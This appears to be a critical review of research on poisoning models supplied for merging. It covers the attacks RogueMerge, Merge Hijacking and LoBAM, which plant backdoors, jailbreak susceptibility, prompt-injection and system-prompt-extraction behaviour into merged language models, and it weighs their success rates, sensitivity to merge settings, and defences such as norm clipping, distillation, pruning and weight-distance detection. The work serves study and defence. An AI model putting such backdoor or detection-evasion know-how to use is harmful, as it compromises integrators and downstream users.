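Some of the rise from 42% to 76% may come from the attack surviving the merge better rather than generalising better to unseen prompts. Zhang's group reports that plain fine-tuning made the attacks nearly perfect before merging. If this includes jailbreaking on unseen in-domain prompts, the supplied model already generalised to them, and its success fell to 4% under task arithmetic because the attack did not survive the merge.

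Making a network robust to changes in its input could also make it robust to changes in its weights, because the two sensitivities share a factor. Suppose one step of a network multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 2, and the loss rises by 0.5 for each unit of the result. The slope of the loss is 0.5 × 2 = 1 with respect to the input and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 with respect to the weight. If training halves the 0.5, it halves both slopes. A penalty on one kind of sensitivity can therefore reduce the other, although in a large network one may fall without the other.

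The ablation can't separate these explanations, because neither the task-arithmetic results nor the TIES results include an attack that uses the prompt-robustness term without simulated merges. Such a test would show how much the term helps an attack that has no other protection against merging. Measuring success on the same prompts before and after the merge, with and without the term, would show whether the term helps the attack generalise to new prompts or survive merging. The term's contribution to backdoors and prompt injection is less certain because the ablation doesn't cover them.

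The ablation supports the claim that the term makes jailbreaking much more reliable on prompts similar to those in the attack set, and may help a little on others. The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy went further than this evidence supports. In their summary, which Zhang, He and colleagues reprint, they credit the term with overcoming earlier attacks' failure to generalise beyond the prompts the attacker used.

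## Do fixed attack vectors survive in language models?

A fixed attack vector is a weight difference that encodes a malicious behaviour. The attacker computes it once, without simulating a merge. Such a vector should fail in a merged language model if merging dilutes planted behaviour, but work if merged models inherit what a supplier plants. The evidence conflicts. Yuan and colleagues report that their attack, Merge Hijacking, succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on merged Llama-3-8B models, but Zhang, He and colleagues measured 0% when they reran it on the same base model.

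### Opposite results for the same attacks

Yuan's group merged three models. The attacker's model classified whether two sentences mean the same thing. One honest model classified whether a sentence answers a question, and the other whether a tweet contains hate speech. The table shows the results under task arithmetic, along with the merged models' accuracy on ordinary inputs. It includes two amplification factors for LoBAM, the rival attack that amplifies the difference between a malicious and an honest model.

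| Model merged in | Attack success rate | Same meaning | Answers question | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model (clean merge) | not reported | 77.8% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| LoBAM, factor 2 | 0.4% | 54.6% | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| LoBAM, factor 3.5 | 100% | 50.6% | 71.8% | 60.8% |
| Merge Hijacking | 100% | 74.4% | 84.6% | 84.8% |

At the higher factor, 3.5, the LoBAM attack always succeeded, but the merged model did no better than random guessing on the attacker's own task. Before merging, the supplied LoBAM model scored 6% on that task at factor 2 and 0% at factor 3.5, so any integrator who tested it would have rejected it. The Merge Hijacking model scored 80.8%, the same as the honest model.

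LoBAM's failure at factor 2 was specific to Llama. With the same factor and tasks, it succeeded 72% to 76% of the time on Qwen-7B and 79% to 88% on Mistral-7B, two other open models. One failed run is therefore weak evidence about fixed attacks in general.

Zhang, He and colleagues compared both attacks with plain fine-tuning and with RogueMerge, on Llama-3-8B models that write longer answers. The success rates below are averaged over task arithmetic, TIES, DELLA and AIM, with in-domain prompts first and out-of-domain prompts second.

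| Threat | Clean merge | Plain fine-tuning | Merge Hijacking | LoBAM | RogueMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 22.5% / 51.9% | 100% / 99.3% |
| Prompt injection | 29.5% / 34.6% | 42.8% / 39% | 43.3% / 42% | 42.3% / 44.4% | 48.3% / 47.3% |
| Jailbreaking | 2% / 27% | 3% / 39.9% | 3.8% / 40.8% | 18.5% / 53.5% | 77.3% / 68.3% |
| System prompt extraction | 7.8% / 8% | 11% / 14.4% | 16.3% / 20.6% | 39.8% / 39.4% | 78% / 78.9% |

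Merge Hijacking clearly beat LoBAM in Yuan's tests once ordinary accuracy was counted, but here it does worse than LoBAM on everything except in-domain prompt injection, where the two are level.

LoBAM's backdoor results also weaken Zhang's argument that a fixed vector fails because errors build up from token to token. Under DELLA, LoBAM's fixed vector produced the attacker's exact text on 73.7% of out-of-domain prompts. Under all four algorithms, it did better on other suppliers' tasks than on the attacker's own. The target text was the same throughout, so errors that build up over its length can't explain that difference.

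But LoBAM again badly degraded most of the models that carried it. The supplied model with the backdoor had a utility ratio of 71% on instruction following, worse than the untrained base model, while a benign model reached 226%. The jailbreaking version was just as bad, so its 53.5% success on out-of-domain prompts comes from a model that few integrators would have merged. Only the prompt-injection version, at 210%, came close to a benign model.

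Merge Hijacking's supplied models had ratios of 161% to 179%, so they kept only about half to three fifths of the honest model's improvement. In Yuan's own experiments, the attack had not reduced the supplied model's performance. The rerun lost both the backdoor and much of the advertised skill, which suggests that settings chosen for small classification tasks did not suit a harder one. Better settings may exist for the harder task, or the method may not extend to it.

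### Success beyond the clean merge

The abstract of *RogueMerge* claims a rise from 20% to 100% for backdoors and from 20% to 80% for jailbreaking. Both starting figures are close to LoBAM's in-domain averages. On out-of-domain prompts, LoBAM scores 51.9% for backdoors and 53.5% for jailbreaking, while RogueMerge scores 99.3% and 68.3%. RogueMerge's lead in jailbreaking is therefore 15 points on out-of-domain prompts, compared with 59 in-domain.

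Comparing an attack with the clean merge matters as much as comparing it with rival attacks. On out-of-domain jailbreaking, RogueMerge reached 68.3%, 41 points above the clean merge, and LoBAM reached 53.5%, 27 points above it. On in-domain prompt injection, RogueMerge scored 19 points above the clean merge, but plain fine-tuning scored 13 points above it, so simulating merges made little difference to this threat.

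Zhang, He and colleagues attribute the small gain to the base model's limited ability to solve the injected problems. They point to Qwen-2.5-7B, a more capable model, on which RogueMerge's out-of-domain success rate under task arithmetic was 56.5%, compared with 47% on Llama. But the clean merge's success rate was also higher on Qwen, at 43.5% compared with 34%, so the attack added 13 points on both models. On in-domain prompts, it added 23 points on Qwen and 20 on Llama.

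System prompt extraction results change when the attacker gets five attempts per system prompt. The averages over the four algorithms were as follows:

| Attack | One attempt, in-domain | Five attempts, in-domain | One attempt, out-of-domain | Five attempts, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean merge | 7.8% | 20.5% | 8% | 26.3% |
| Merge Hijacking | 16.3% | 33.8% | 20.6% | 40.9% |
| LoBAM | 39.8% | 68.8% | 39.4% | 71.9% |
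| RogueMerge | 78% | 88.8% | 78.9% | 92.9% |

RogueMerge's lead over LoBAM falls from about 39 points to about 20. A patient attacker could achieve most of RogueMerge's effect with a fixed vector if an integrator accepted a supplied model with a utility ratio of 137% instead of 226%.

### What samples of 100 prompts can show

RogueMerge's in-domain jailbreaking rate under task arithmetic was 76 successes in 100 prompts. The standard error of such a rate is:

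√(0.76 × 0.24 / 100) ≈ 0.043

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 8 points, so the true rate is probably between 68% and 84%. The formula doesn't work at 0%, where it would give a margin of zero. But an attack that worked 3% of the time would fail on all 100 prompts in about one test in 20. Zhang's 0% for Merge Hijacking is therefore compatible with a true rate of a few per cent, but not with one near 92%. Yuan's group used 500 test inputs per task, which gives a margin of just over 2 points around their 92%, so chance in the choice of prompts cannot explain the conflict.

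Some of the smaller gaps may be sampling noise. RogueMerge beat Merge Hijacking by 5 points on in-domain prompt injection, but the margin of error on such a difference is about 14 points for two separate samples of 100 prompts. Averaging over four merging algorithms narrows that margin, but by less than 400 independent results would, because the algorithms share the same prompts and the same malicious model.

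A paired comparison would be more sensitive, since both attacks faced the same test sets. Suppose that on one set of 100 prompts, RogueMerge succeeded wherever its rival did and on five more. If the two attacks were equally good, a five-to-nil split in either direction would still occur by chance once in 16 tests. Readers can't make this comparison because the published totals don't show which prompts each attack succeeded on.

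Zhang's group also says that RogueMerge had the highest success rate in all settings. But on in-domain prompt injection under DELLA, Merge Hijacking scored 46% and RogueMerge 45%. That difference of one prompt is too small to show which attack is better, but the claim is still too strong for prompt injection. For backdoors and system prompt extraction, RogueMerge's lead on single attempts is much larger than the sampling error.

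These margins cover only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Retraining the same malicious model with a different random seed would produce a different task vector, which might survive merging better or worse. The main tables in both papers give single rates with no spread across training runs. This omission matters most for LoBAM, whose success on out-of-domain backdoor prompts ranged from 25.3% to 73.7% depending on the merging algorithm.

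### Differences between the experiments

Both groups started from Llama-3-8B and used LoRA, but little else was the same.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Short classification questions | Instruction following, mathematics, multilingual and medical questions |
| Attacker's target text | One fixed word | A short web address |
| Models merged | Three | Four, or five for jailbreaking |
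| Training examples per honest model | 500 | 20,000 |

The longer target is one likely cause. Yuan and colleagues found that success fell as the target text grew longer. They attribute this to the merged models having learned to give answers of a word or two, which made them stop before the target was complete. Zhang's explanation, that one wrong token makes the rest go wrong, would also account for the fall. Reading the failed outputs would help distinguish the two, since they would be correct but cut short if Yuan's group is right and would go wrong partway through if Zhang is right. Models trained to write long answers should not tend to stop early, so if Yuan's group is right, length should reduce success less in Zhang's setting.

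The number of merged models is a less promising explanation. Yuan's group increased it from two to six, and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time.

Training data may matter more. Yuan's benign models were trained on 500 examples four times each, or 2,000 in all, while Zhang's were trained on 20,000. Longer training usually moves the weights further from the base model, so the benign update in Zhang's merges was probably larger and disrupted the attack more. Consistent with this, when Yuan's group merged a malicious model with two mathematics models published by other developers, the attack's success rate fell to 81.2% on the sentence-comparison task and 76.8% on school mathematics problems. However, that test used the newer Llama 3.1 as its base model, so the results aren't directly comparable, and both rates are still far above 0%.

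Merge Hijacking also succeeded more often when the attacker used more datasets to build the backdoor vector: about 87% of the time with one dataset and 100% with four. Yuan's group took these datasets from short text-classification tasks, which are more like the tasks in its own merges than like Zhang's.

Amplification could turn a moderate weakening into complete failure. The next table shows the results on the attacker's own task when Yuan's group changed the amplification factor.

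| Amplification factor | Attack success rate | Accuracy on the attacker's task | Accuracy on answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 76.8% | 85.4% |
| 1.5 | 55.6% | 76.2% | 85.0% |
| 1.8 | 99.6% | 75.4% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 74.0% | 81.4% |
| 3 | 100% | 69.0% | 69.8% |

The attack's success rate rose from zero to nearly 100% between factors of 1 and 1.8, and by 3 the merged model was visibly damaged. (Oddly, the published success rate on the two honest suppliers' tasks is 100% at every factor.) The usable range was therefore roughly 1.8 to 2.5. In a merge with more interference, the lower limit would probably rise, and it might pass the upper one, so that no factor would both work and go unnoticed. Even where a good factor exists, an attacker who doesn't know the merge can't find it by trial and error. This sensitivity to the factor is the best reason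 to think that fixed vectors are unreliable, though the group that published the results considers its fixed vector effective.

However, the table is hard to reconcile with the test of two to six models. If the coefficients in that test were equal and summed to 1, a six-model merge would have multiplied the attacker's doubled vector by one sixth, leaving it at one third of its original strength. A three-model merge at factor 1 leaves the vector at the same strength, and it scored 0% on the attacker's own task. One of the two results must depend on something besides the strength of the vector.

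The results may also depend on who ran the tests. Each group tuned its own attack, ran its rivals' attacks itself, and found its own to be the best. Zhang's group used Merge Hijacking for its original purpose, backdoors, but had to replace the training loss to test the other three threats, so those rows describe an adaptation that Yuan's group never proposed. Yuan's group, in turn, ran BadMerging, the attack on image classifiers, without its optimised trigger. The backdoor then failed even before merging, so the 0% reported after merging doesn't show whether BadMerging can survive a merge.

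RogueMerge's success also varied between models. Its backdoor worked on 73% of in-domain and 88.7% of out-of-domain prompts under task arithmetic on Qwen-2.5-7B. It worked on 79.2% of all prompts on the newer Qwen3 and on 100% on Granite 3.3, an 8-billion-weight model. These rates are high, but the near-perfect rate in the main comparison is partly specific to Llama.

### Did earlier attacks cover only classifiers?

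Zhang, He and colleagues write that earlier work studied only backdoors in merged classifiers, and describe both LoBAM and Merge Hijacking as designed for classification. They are right about LoBAM, whose designers worked on image models, but wrong about Merge Hijacking, which Yuan and colleagues presented as an attack on merged language models at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025.

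Most of the tasks in that work were classification, but the models answered by generating text. Yuan and colleagues also tested mathematics and programming by planting the backdoor in a mathematics model and merging that model with another developer's published code model. In the merged model, the backdoor succeeded on 97.4% of school mathematics problems and 93.0% of programming problems, with no loss of ordinary performance. This is the result in Yuan's work closest to Zhang's setting, but Zhang's group does not discuss it. The merge involved only two models, so the attacker's share was probably larger than in Zhang's merges.

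Nor did earlier work study only backdoors. *Merger-as-a-Stealer*, the attack on private data, appears in Zhang's own list of references.

The conference reviewers repeated the claim about classifiers and added that earlier attacks assume known merge settings, but Yuan's attack does not. It would be accurate to say more narrowly that Zhang's group tested four kinds of threat on merged language models with long, open-ended answers, while earlier attacks had mostly been tested on short ones.

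### A test that would settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would change one difference between the two papers at a time. It could start from Yuan's three-model merge, where Merge Hijacking succeeds, and replace the one-word target with Zhang's web address. If the success rate fell sharply, the target's length would be the cause. The next run would restore the one-word target and train the honest models on 20,000 examples instead of 500. A third would use the one-word target and 500 examples but switch to tasks with long answers. These differences may matter only in combination, so a full version would run all eight combinations of the two targets, two amounts of training and two kinds of task.

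The group that designed each attack should supply it, or at least approve its settings. The designers could tune the amplification factor on one set of merges, and a third party would measure success on merges the designers had not seen. Attacks should count only if the supplied model performs within an agreed margin of an honest model on its advertised task. This rule would stop LoBAM from winning by wrecking the model, but it might also leave LoBAM unable to compete.

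Five hundred prompts per condition would cut the margin of error on a rate near 50% to about 4 points, and three or more training runs per attack would show how much the results vary by chance. The training would take modest compute, since an ordinary specialist model in Zhang's experiments trained in about two hours on two graphics processors. Zhang's group says it will give verified academic researchers its code and malicious task vectors on request, so an outside team could run RogueMerge without rebuilding it.

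## How much the outcome depends on the merge settings

Someone who publishes a model can't control how others merge it, but Zhang and colleagues claim that RogueMerge works across the settings integrators normally use. They tested this by changing one setting at a time and keeping the others at their defaults: task arithmetic, coefficients of 0.3 for the benign models, and four models in the merge, plus a safety-trained fifth for jailbreaking. Most of these tests cover only backdoors and jailbreaking. Unless stated otherwise, the success rates below pool in-domain and out-of-domain prompts. Each of the two threats has 400 prompts in total, so a jailbreaking rate near 70% has a margin of error of four or five points.

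### Changing the coefficients

Zhang's group varied the attacker's coefficient from 0.25 to 0.4 and kept the benign ones fixed. The attack worked throughout, though success fell slightly at the lower end, and on in-domain prompts it rose markedly as the coefficient grew. But this is a mild test. During training, the attacker draws coefficients from what the researchers call a common range, and they describe 0.25 to 0.4 in much the same way, so the sweep may cover only values that the attacker had already trained for.

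Raising the benign coefficients leaves the attacker's contribution alone and increases the interference. The researchers drew each benign coefficient at random from a range, with these results:

| Benign coefficients | Backdoor | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (default) | 99.3% | 69.8% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 99.3% | 74% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 99% | 68.5% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 85.5% | 65.8% |

The backdoor lost 14 points in the top range. The merged model's utility ratio also fell there, from 132% to 128%, so an integrator would give up a little utility for the protection. Jailbreaking fell by only four points, which could be chance. But the safety-trained model's coefficient stayed fixed in those runs, so the model most likely to counteract the attack gained no weight. An integrator worried about safety might raise that coefficient first, but the table doesn't show the effect of doing so.

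### Adding and swapping models

Jailbreaking success fell from 88% with three merged tasks to 69.8% with four, the default, and 63.8% with five. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution. But if the coefficients stayed at their defaults, the attacker's contribution didn't shrink, so the loss must have come from interference.

The choice of models mattered less than their number. Replacing the mathematics or medical specialist with a programming one made almost no difference, and it mattered little whether the malicious model was advertised for instruction following, medical knowledge or multilingual skills. However, all these specialists were trained with the same recipe, on 20,000 examples each. Models from unrelated suppliers would vary far more in their training and in how far their weights had moved. When Yuan and colleagues merged their malicious model with other developers'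 published models, its success rate dropped to about 80%.

The benign-coefficient test gives a rough idea of what larger merges might do to the backdoor. If three benign vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, a coefficient of 0.3 gives them a combined length of:

0.3 × √3 ≈ 0.52

Coefficients averaging 0.45 raise this length to 0.78. With coefficients of 0.3, it would take about seven benign models to reach the same length. Merging those seven with the attacker's model might therefore leave the backdoor working roughly 85% of the time, as long as the integrator kept the attacker's coefficient at 0.3. The estimate would not apply to a plain average of the eight models, because every coefficient, including the attacker's, would then be one eighth.

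### Six merging algorithms

Zhang's group ran all six algorithms at their suggested settings. The in-domain backdoor worked every time under each of them. The other threats varied more:

| Algorithm | Backdoor, out-of-domain | System prompt extraction, in-domain | Jailbreaking, in-domain | Jailbreaking, out-of-domain | Clean merge, jailbreaking out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DELLA | 100% | 76% | 54% | 61.3% | 20.3% |
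| Task arithmetic | 99% | 78% | 76% | 67.7% | 18.3% |
| Model Breadcrumbs | 98.3% | 75% | 80% | 72.3% | 32% |
| AIM | 99% | 78% | 87% | 71.7% | 33% |
| DARE | 96.3% | 64% | 89% | 66.3% | 26.7% |
| TIES | 99.3% | 80% | 92% | 72.3% | 36.3% |

The attacker had simulated only the basic formula, so these results are good evidence that the attack carries over to algorithms it was not trained for. Zhang and colleagues think it carries over because it uses the weights that matter most to a model's behaviour, and all six algorithms preserve those weights.

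The researchers attribute the low jailbreaking rate under DELLA to its sampling, which favours large entries and so could discard small ones that the attack needs. That explanation doesn't fit the rest of the table very well. TIES also removes small entries, yet jailbreaking succeeded most often under TIES. The researchers also consider backdoors more fragile than jailbreaking, but DELLA left the backdoor intact.

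The safety-trained model may be a better explanation, since only the jailbreaking merges contain it. Among the clean merges, out-of-domain jailbreaks succeeded least often on those made with task arithmetic and DELLA, which suggests that these two algorithms preserve more of the safety training. They also had the lowest in-domain jailbreaking rates under attack. Repeating the merges without the safety-trained model would show whether DELLA weakens the attack itself or strengthens the effect of the safety training.

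### A different checkpoint or base model

An attacker may know that integrators merge Llama-3-8B models but not which version those models started from. Zhang's group simulated this by training the benign specialists from a further-pretrained version of Llama-3-8B, while the attacker trained against the original. The backdoor's success rate fell from 99.3% to 84.3%, while jailbreaking stayed about the same, at 71.5%. The test used only one alternative checkpoint, and a version further from the original could weaken the attack more.

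The next table covers other base models. The attacker knew each base model and trained a new malicious model for it. The results therefore show how widely the method applies, but not what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong base. The Qwen-2.5-7B row pools the published in-domain and out-of-domain rates.

| Base model | Backdoor | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking | System prompt extraction |
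|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3% | 49% | 69.8% | 78% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84.8% | 56.7% | 84.5% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3 | 79.2% | 54.3% | 80.0% | 98.7% |
| Granite 3.3 | 100% | 54% | 79.3% | 87.7% |

The backdoor was the most reliable of the four attacks on Llama but not on either Qwen model, where system prompt extraction almost always succeeded. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extraction is easier on Qwen because it marks the system prompt with explicit tokens. Even clean Qwen-2.5-7B merges revealed the prompt in 25% of in-domain attempts, compared with 9% for Llama.

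### Do small coefficients waste the supplied skill?

Zhang's group did not test coefficients near 0.1. The group argues that integrators rarely choose such low values because the supplied model would then contribute too little of its skill, but gives no figures on what integrators choose.

An experiment by Yuan and colleagues supports the argument. They varied the malicious model's share of a three-model merge, with the three coefficients always adding up to 1. At low shares the attack mostly failed, but the merged model's performance on the advertised skill was also near random guessing. The attack still had a high success rate at a share of 0.2.

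The task scores in *RogueMerge* are less clear-cut. They allow a comparison between each honest specialist and the clean merge under task arithmetic:

| Task | Base model | Specialist alone | Clean merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 20.3 | 45.9 | 29.7 |
| Mathematics | 53.6 | 60.0 | 60.5 |
| Multilingual questions | 43.4 | 45.4 | 46.0 |
| Medical questions | 15.2 | 18.7 | 19.1 |

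For instruction following, the merged model kept only 37% of the specialist's improvement. Cutting the coefficient to a third would leave very little of that improvement, so the group's argument works well for the task it advertised its malicious model for. On the other three tasks, the merged model did at least as well as the specialist, perhaps with help from the other models. An integrator might be able to lower the coefficients for those tasks considerably without losing much performance.

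The earlier one-weight example shows why a coefficient of 0.1 could be hard for the attacker. A change of 2.85 worked best for coefficients of 0.25 and 0.4, but at 0.1 it moves the weight only to 0.285. The worst-case loss is then 0.66, nearly as bad as the 0.72 from plain fine-tuning at 0.25. Training for 0.1 and 0.4 together doesn't help, because the best compromise, a change of about 2.76, still has a loss of 0.68 at 0.1. Real attacks may escape this trade-off, since a backdoor that is stronger than necessary still works. Pawlak's group got image backdoors through ten-model merges at 0.1 more than 97% of the time by combining several attack vectors, so a small coefficient doesn't guarantee safety.

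Integrators have a reason to use small coefficients when they merge many models. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged random selections from twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models. They wanted a better general model and did not try to preserve any specialist's skill. Only a quarter of the individual versions beat their base model's average score on 16 benchmarks. With task arithmetic, 49% of two-model merges, 88% of four-model merges and every merge of six or more models did. The average gain rose from 0.5 points with four models to 1.0 with twelve.

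Hitit and colleagues give a formula that adds the task vectors at full strength, but they describe the effect as averaging. If the merges were averages, each model in the largest merges had a coefficient of about 0.08. For TIES, they settled on a scaling coefficient of 0.1 and kept only the top 10% of entries, half the share its designers recommend. Zhang and colleagues did not vary these settings, so their 92% jailbreaking rate under TIES may not hold for an integrator who uses the values Hitit and colleagues chose. But TIES merges gained less than 0.2 points on average, so integrators would lose little by choosing another method.

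### Merges that nobody has attacked yet

Zhang's group merged at most five tasks and calls three to five common practice. The largest model whose size it reports has about 8 billion weights, but researchers have merged models with up to 64 billion. The attack could be easier on larger models if their task vectors interfere less. It could also be harder if benign skills survive at smaller coefficients and integrators therefore use smaller ones.

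Merges of models with different architectures are also untested, and the conference reviewers listed this as an open question. Few methods for such merges exist. Zhang and colleagues say an attacker could adapt the simulation to these merges, but the attacker would have to simulate whatever method the integrator used to match up the weights.

The tests also changed only one setting at a time, so they don't show how the changes combine. Merging five tasks, using a mismatched checkpoint and raising the benign coefficients each weakened the attack on at least one threat, and a real merge could involve all three. Their effects might add up, or a backdoor weakened by two of them might stop working once the third is added. Randomly sampling all the settings together would be a better test of how the attack performs when the attacker doesn't know them than varying each one separately.

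Some integrators don't set coefficients by hand. *Model Merging* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that tests many combinations of coefficients and refines the ones that score well. None of the sweeps uses such a search. It could help an attacker, because RogueMerge's malicious models improved the merged model's instruction following, and a search that scores merged models on instruction following might give the malicious ones a larger coefficient.

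### How developers choose models to merge

Hugging Face, the largest public platform for models, held 1.86 million models when *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped how they descend from each other. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) puts the growth at more than 100,000 models a month.

Merges are common among models that compete on benchmarks. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) used models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models. In one set of 143 models with known ancestry, 81 were merges. That set is weak evidence about the platform as a whole, because most models there never enter a ranking. By contrast, the three kinds of derived model with the most downloads are fine-tuned models (21% of downloads), models with continued pretraining (16%) and compressed versions (4%), according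 to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Merges, if counted separately, therefore have a smaller share than any of these.

People who merge models tend to choose them by their base model and their skills. The experiments in *Model Merging* used 27 public models, all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. Zhang and colleagues cite a Japanese mathematics model whose developers picked community models for their skill in Japanese and mathematical reasoning.

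Fewer models are suitable for merging than the totals suggest. *MergeBench* (2025), a merging benchmark whose conventions RogueMerge's experiments follow, trained its own specialists because public ones were too uneven. Many came from outdated base models, and some with the same base still couldn't be merged because they split text into tokens differently. Good models for mathematics and programming were fairly easy to find, but good multilingual ones were scarce. An attacker could exploit that scarcity by offering a strong multilingual model. RogueMerge worked about as well from a multilingual model as from one for instruction following.

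Documentation gives integrators limited help in checking where a model came from. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had a model card, the page on which a supplier describes a model, and that cards tend to get shorter and more standardised from one generation of models to the next. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), only 49.2% of the models collected from the platform had a tag stating their task. These figures don't show how often integrators check what suppliers disclose, and a malicious supplier can write a convincing card.

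### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The published success rates come from merges the researchers did themselves. Zhang and colleagues say they worked in isolated environments and put no malicious weights into public repositories. Yuan and colleagues describe one test as an attack on real-world models, but only the benign models were real-world ones, which they downloaded and merged with their own malicious model. Such experiments can't show whether anyone has tried to attack an unsuspecting integrator.

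A lack of reported incidents would not settle the matter either, because attackers may have easier options, such as publishing a malicious model for people to use without merging it, or their attacks may have gone unnoticed. A backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger, and a merged model that is unusually easy to jailbreak looks much like one with poor safety training. Tracing the fault to one supplier would require a record of which models went into the merge and at what coefficients, and many public models have no documentation.

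## Can the attack be detected or removed?

An integrator who distrusts a supplied model can try to weaken any attack it carries, or try to detect one and leave the model out. Zhang and colleagues tested both approaches against RogueMerge, using task arithmetic on Llama-3-8B, and pooled the attack's success rates across in-domain and out-of-domain prompts. A defence has removed everything the attacker added if it brings those rates down to the clean merge's, which on the same prompts work out at 0% for backdoors, 33.7% for prompt injection, 14.5% for jailbreaking and 7% for system prompt extraction.

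### Limiting the size of task vectors

Norm clipping sets a maximum length for task vectors and shrinks any longer vector to that length without changing its direction. It comes from federated learning, in which many participants train one shared model and some of them may cheat. Under task arithmetic, shrinking a vector has the same effect as lowering its coefficient. If a vector has length 3 and the limit is 1.5, clipping halves every entry, so a coefficient of 0.3 acts like one of 0.15. RogueMerge trains for the coefficients that integrators commonly use, and a strict limit may push the malicious vector's effective coefficient below that range.

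The table gives attack success rates after merging, with the merged model's utility ratio in brackets.

| Limit | Backdoor | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking | System prompt extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% (132%) | 49% (133%) | 69.8% (128%) | 78% (129%) |
| 1.5 | 80% (130%) | 45.3% (128%) | 46.5% (117%) | 67.7% (126%) |
| 1.0 | 40.5% (123%) | 44% (128%) | 40.3% (115%) | 68.3% (126%) |
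| 0.5 | 0% (112%) | 36.7% (121%) | 29.5% (114%) | 66% (112%) |
| Clean merge, no limit | 0% (123%) | 33.7% (123%) | 14.5% (123%) | 7% (123%) |

Zhang and colleagues call the loss of utility prohibitive. For the backdoor, they measure that loss from the 132% that the malicious merge scored without a limit. But nine of those points came from the attacker's own training, and merging only honest models would have given 123%. The middle limit keeps utility at 123% and cuts the backdoor's success rate from 99.3% to 40.5%, which is still dangerous, especially if the attacker can try again. The strictest limit removes the backdoor completely but keeps only about half of the 23-point improvement from honest merging. Some integrators might accept that substantial loss for sensitive work.

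The researchers do not report results for a clipped clean merge, so the effect of clipping on an honest merge is unknown. This matters because an integrator has to set the limit before knowing whether any supplier is malicious. Clipping at the middle limit would have almost no effect on honest vectors if most are shorter than that limit. If they are longer, a clipped clean merge would score below 123%, and every integrator who used the limit would get a lower score even without an attack.

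The researchers also describe prompt injection and system prompt extraction as largely unaffected by clipping. This is right for system prompt extraction, which still succeeded 66% of the time under the strictest limit, but misleading for prompt injection. Before clipping, RogueMerge raised the injection success rate only about 15 points above the clean merge's. The strictest limit cut that gain to 3 points, which could be chance, with utility at 121%. Part of the drop may have occurred because the merged model answered the injected questions less well.

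These tests used the standard attack. An attacker who expected a size limit and trained with it in mind might do better.

### Repairing the supplied model

An integrator can also change the supplied model before merging it. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways to do this. The table again gives success rates after merging, with utility ratios where they published them.

| Treatment | Backdoor | Prompt injection | Jailbreaking | System prompt extraction |
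|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% (132%) | 49% (133%) | 69.8% (128%) | 78% (129%) |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 98.3% (132%) | 49% (134%) | 58.3% (128%) | 77.3% (128%) |
| Distillation | 59.8% (130%) | 45% (135%) | 65.5% (126%) | 74% (128%) |
| Pruning | not tested | 45% | 63% | 37.3% |

Fine-tuning on clean instruction-following data had little effect on the backdoor, and more passes over the data didn't help. The clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change what the model does when the trigger appears. Only jailbreaking fell by more than chance would explain. The researchers suggest that the weights behind harmful answers lie close to those behind instruction following, so changing one set disturbs the other.

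Distillation trains a model to imitate the outputs of another, called the teacher. The teacher here was a smaller instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion weights. Imitating it cut the backdoor's success rate by almost 40 points and lowered utility by only two. The middle size limit cut the backdoor's success rate further, but with a worse trade-off against utility. The success rates of the other three attacks fell by about four points each under distillation, which could be chance.

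Both treatments need clean data and further training, and avoiding these is much of merging's appeal. The integrator doesn't know which model is malicious, so they would have to treat every supplied model. The published tests cover treating only the malicious one, with clean data for its advertised task. Training a mathematics or medical model on the same instruction data could weaken its specialist skill, and the utility ratios above would not show that. The researchers also note that they had not adapted the attack to either treatment.

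Pruning sets selected weights to zero. The researchers adapted a method that finds the weights most responsible for harmful answers, and gave it examples of each attack. They describe the reductions as slight. That is fair for prompt injection and jailbreaking, but the rate of system prompt extraction fell from 78% to 37.3% with almost no loss of utility. RogueMerge had raised that rate 71 percentage points above the clean merge's, and pruning removed 41 of those points.

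System prompt extraction was also the threat that size limits affected least, so the two defences might work well together, but the researchers did not test the combination. Pruning has a more basic weakness because the integrator must guess the threat and have examples of it. For a backdoor with an unknown trigger, the integrator has no examples, which is presumably why the table has a gap there.

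### Comparing weights and scanning for backdoors

Other checks look for signs of an attack without changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues calculated each task vector's average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) from the others in the merge. In the jailbreaking test, the malicious vector's average was 0.9634, within the benign vectors' range of 0.9625 to 0.9798. They also calculated a silhouette score for all the malicious and benign vectors, which is near 1 when two groups are well separated and near 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.0215.

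This result is unsurprising because task vectors for different tasks already point in nearly unrelated directions, so a malicious vector's direction does not make it stand out. Comparing a suspect vector with benign vectors for the same advertised task might work better, because those vectors have much more in common with each other. The distance test compared vectors only within a merge of models specialized for different tasks, so it doesn't show whether this would work.

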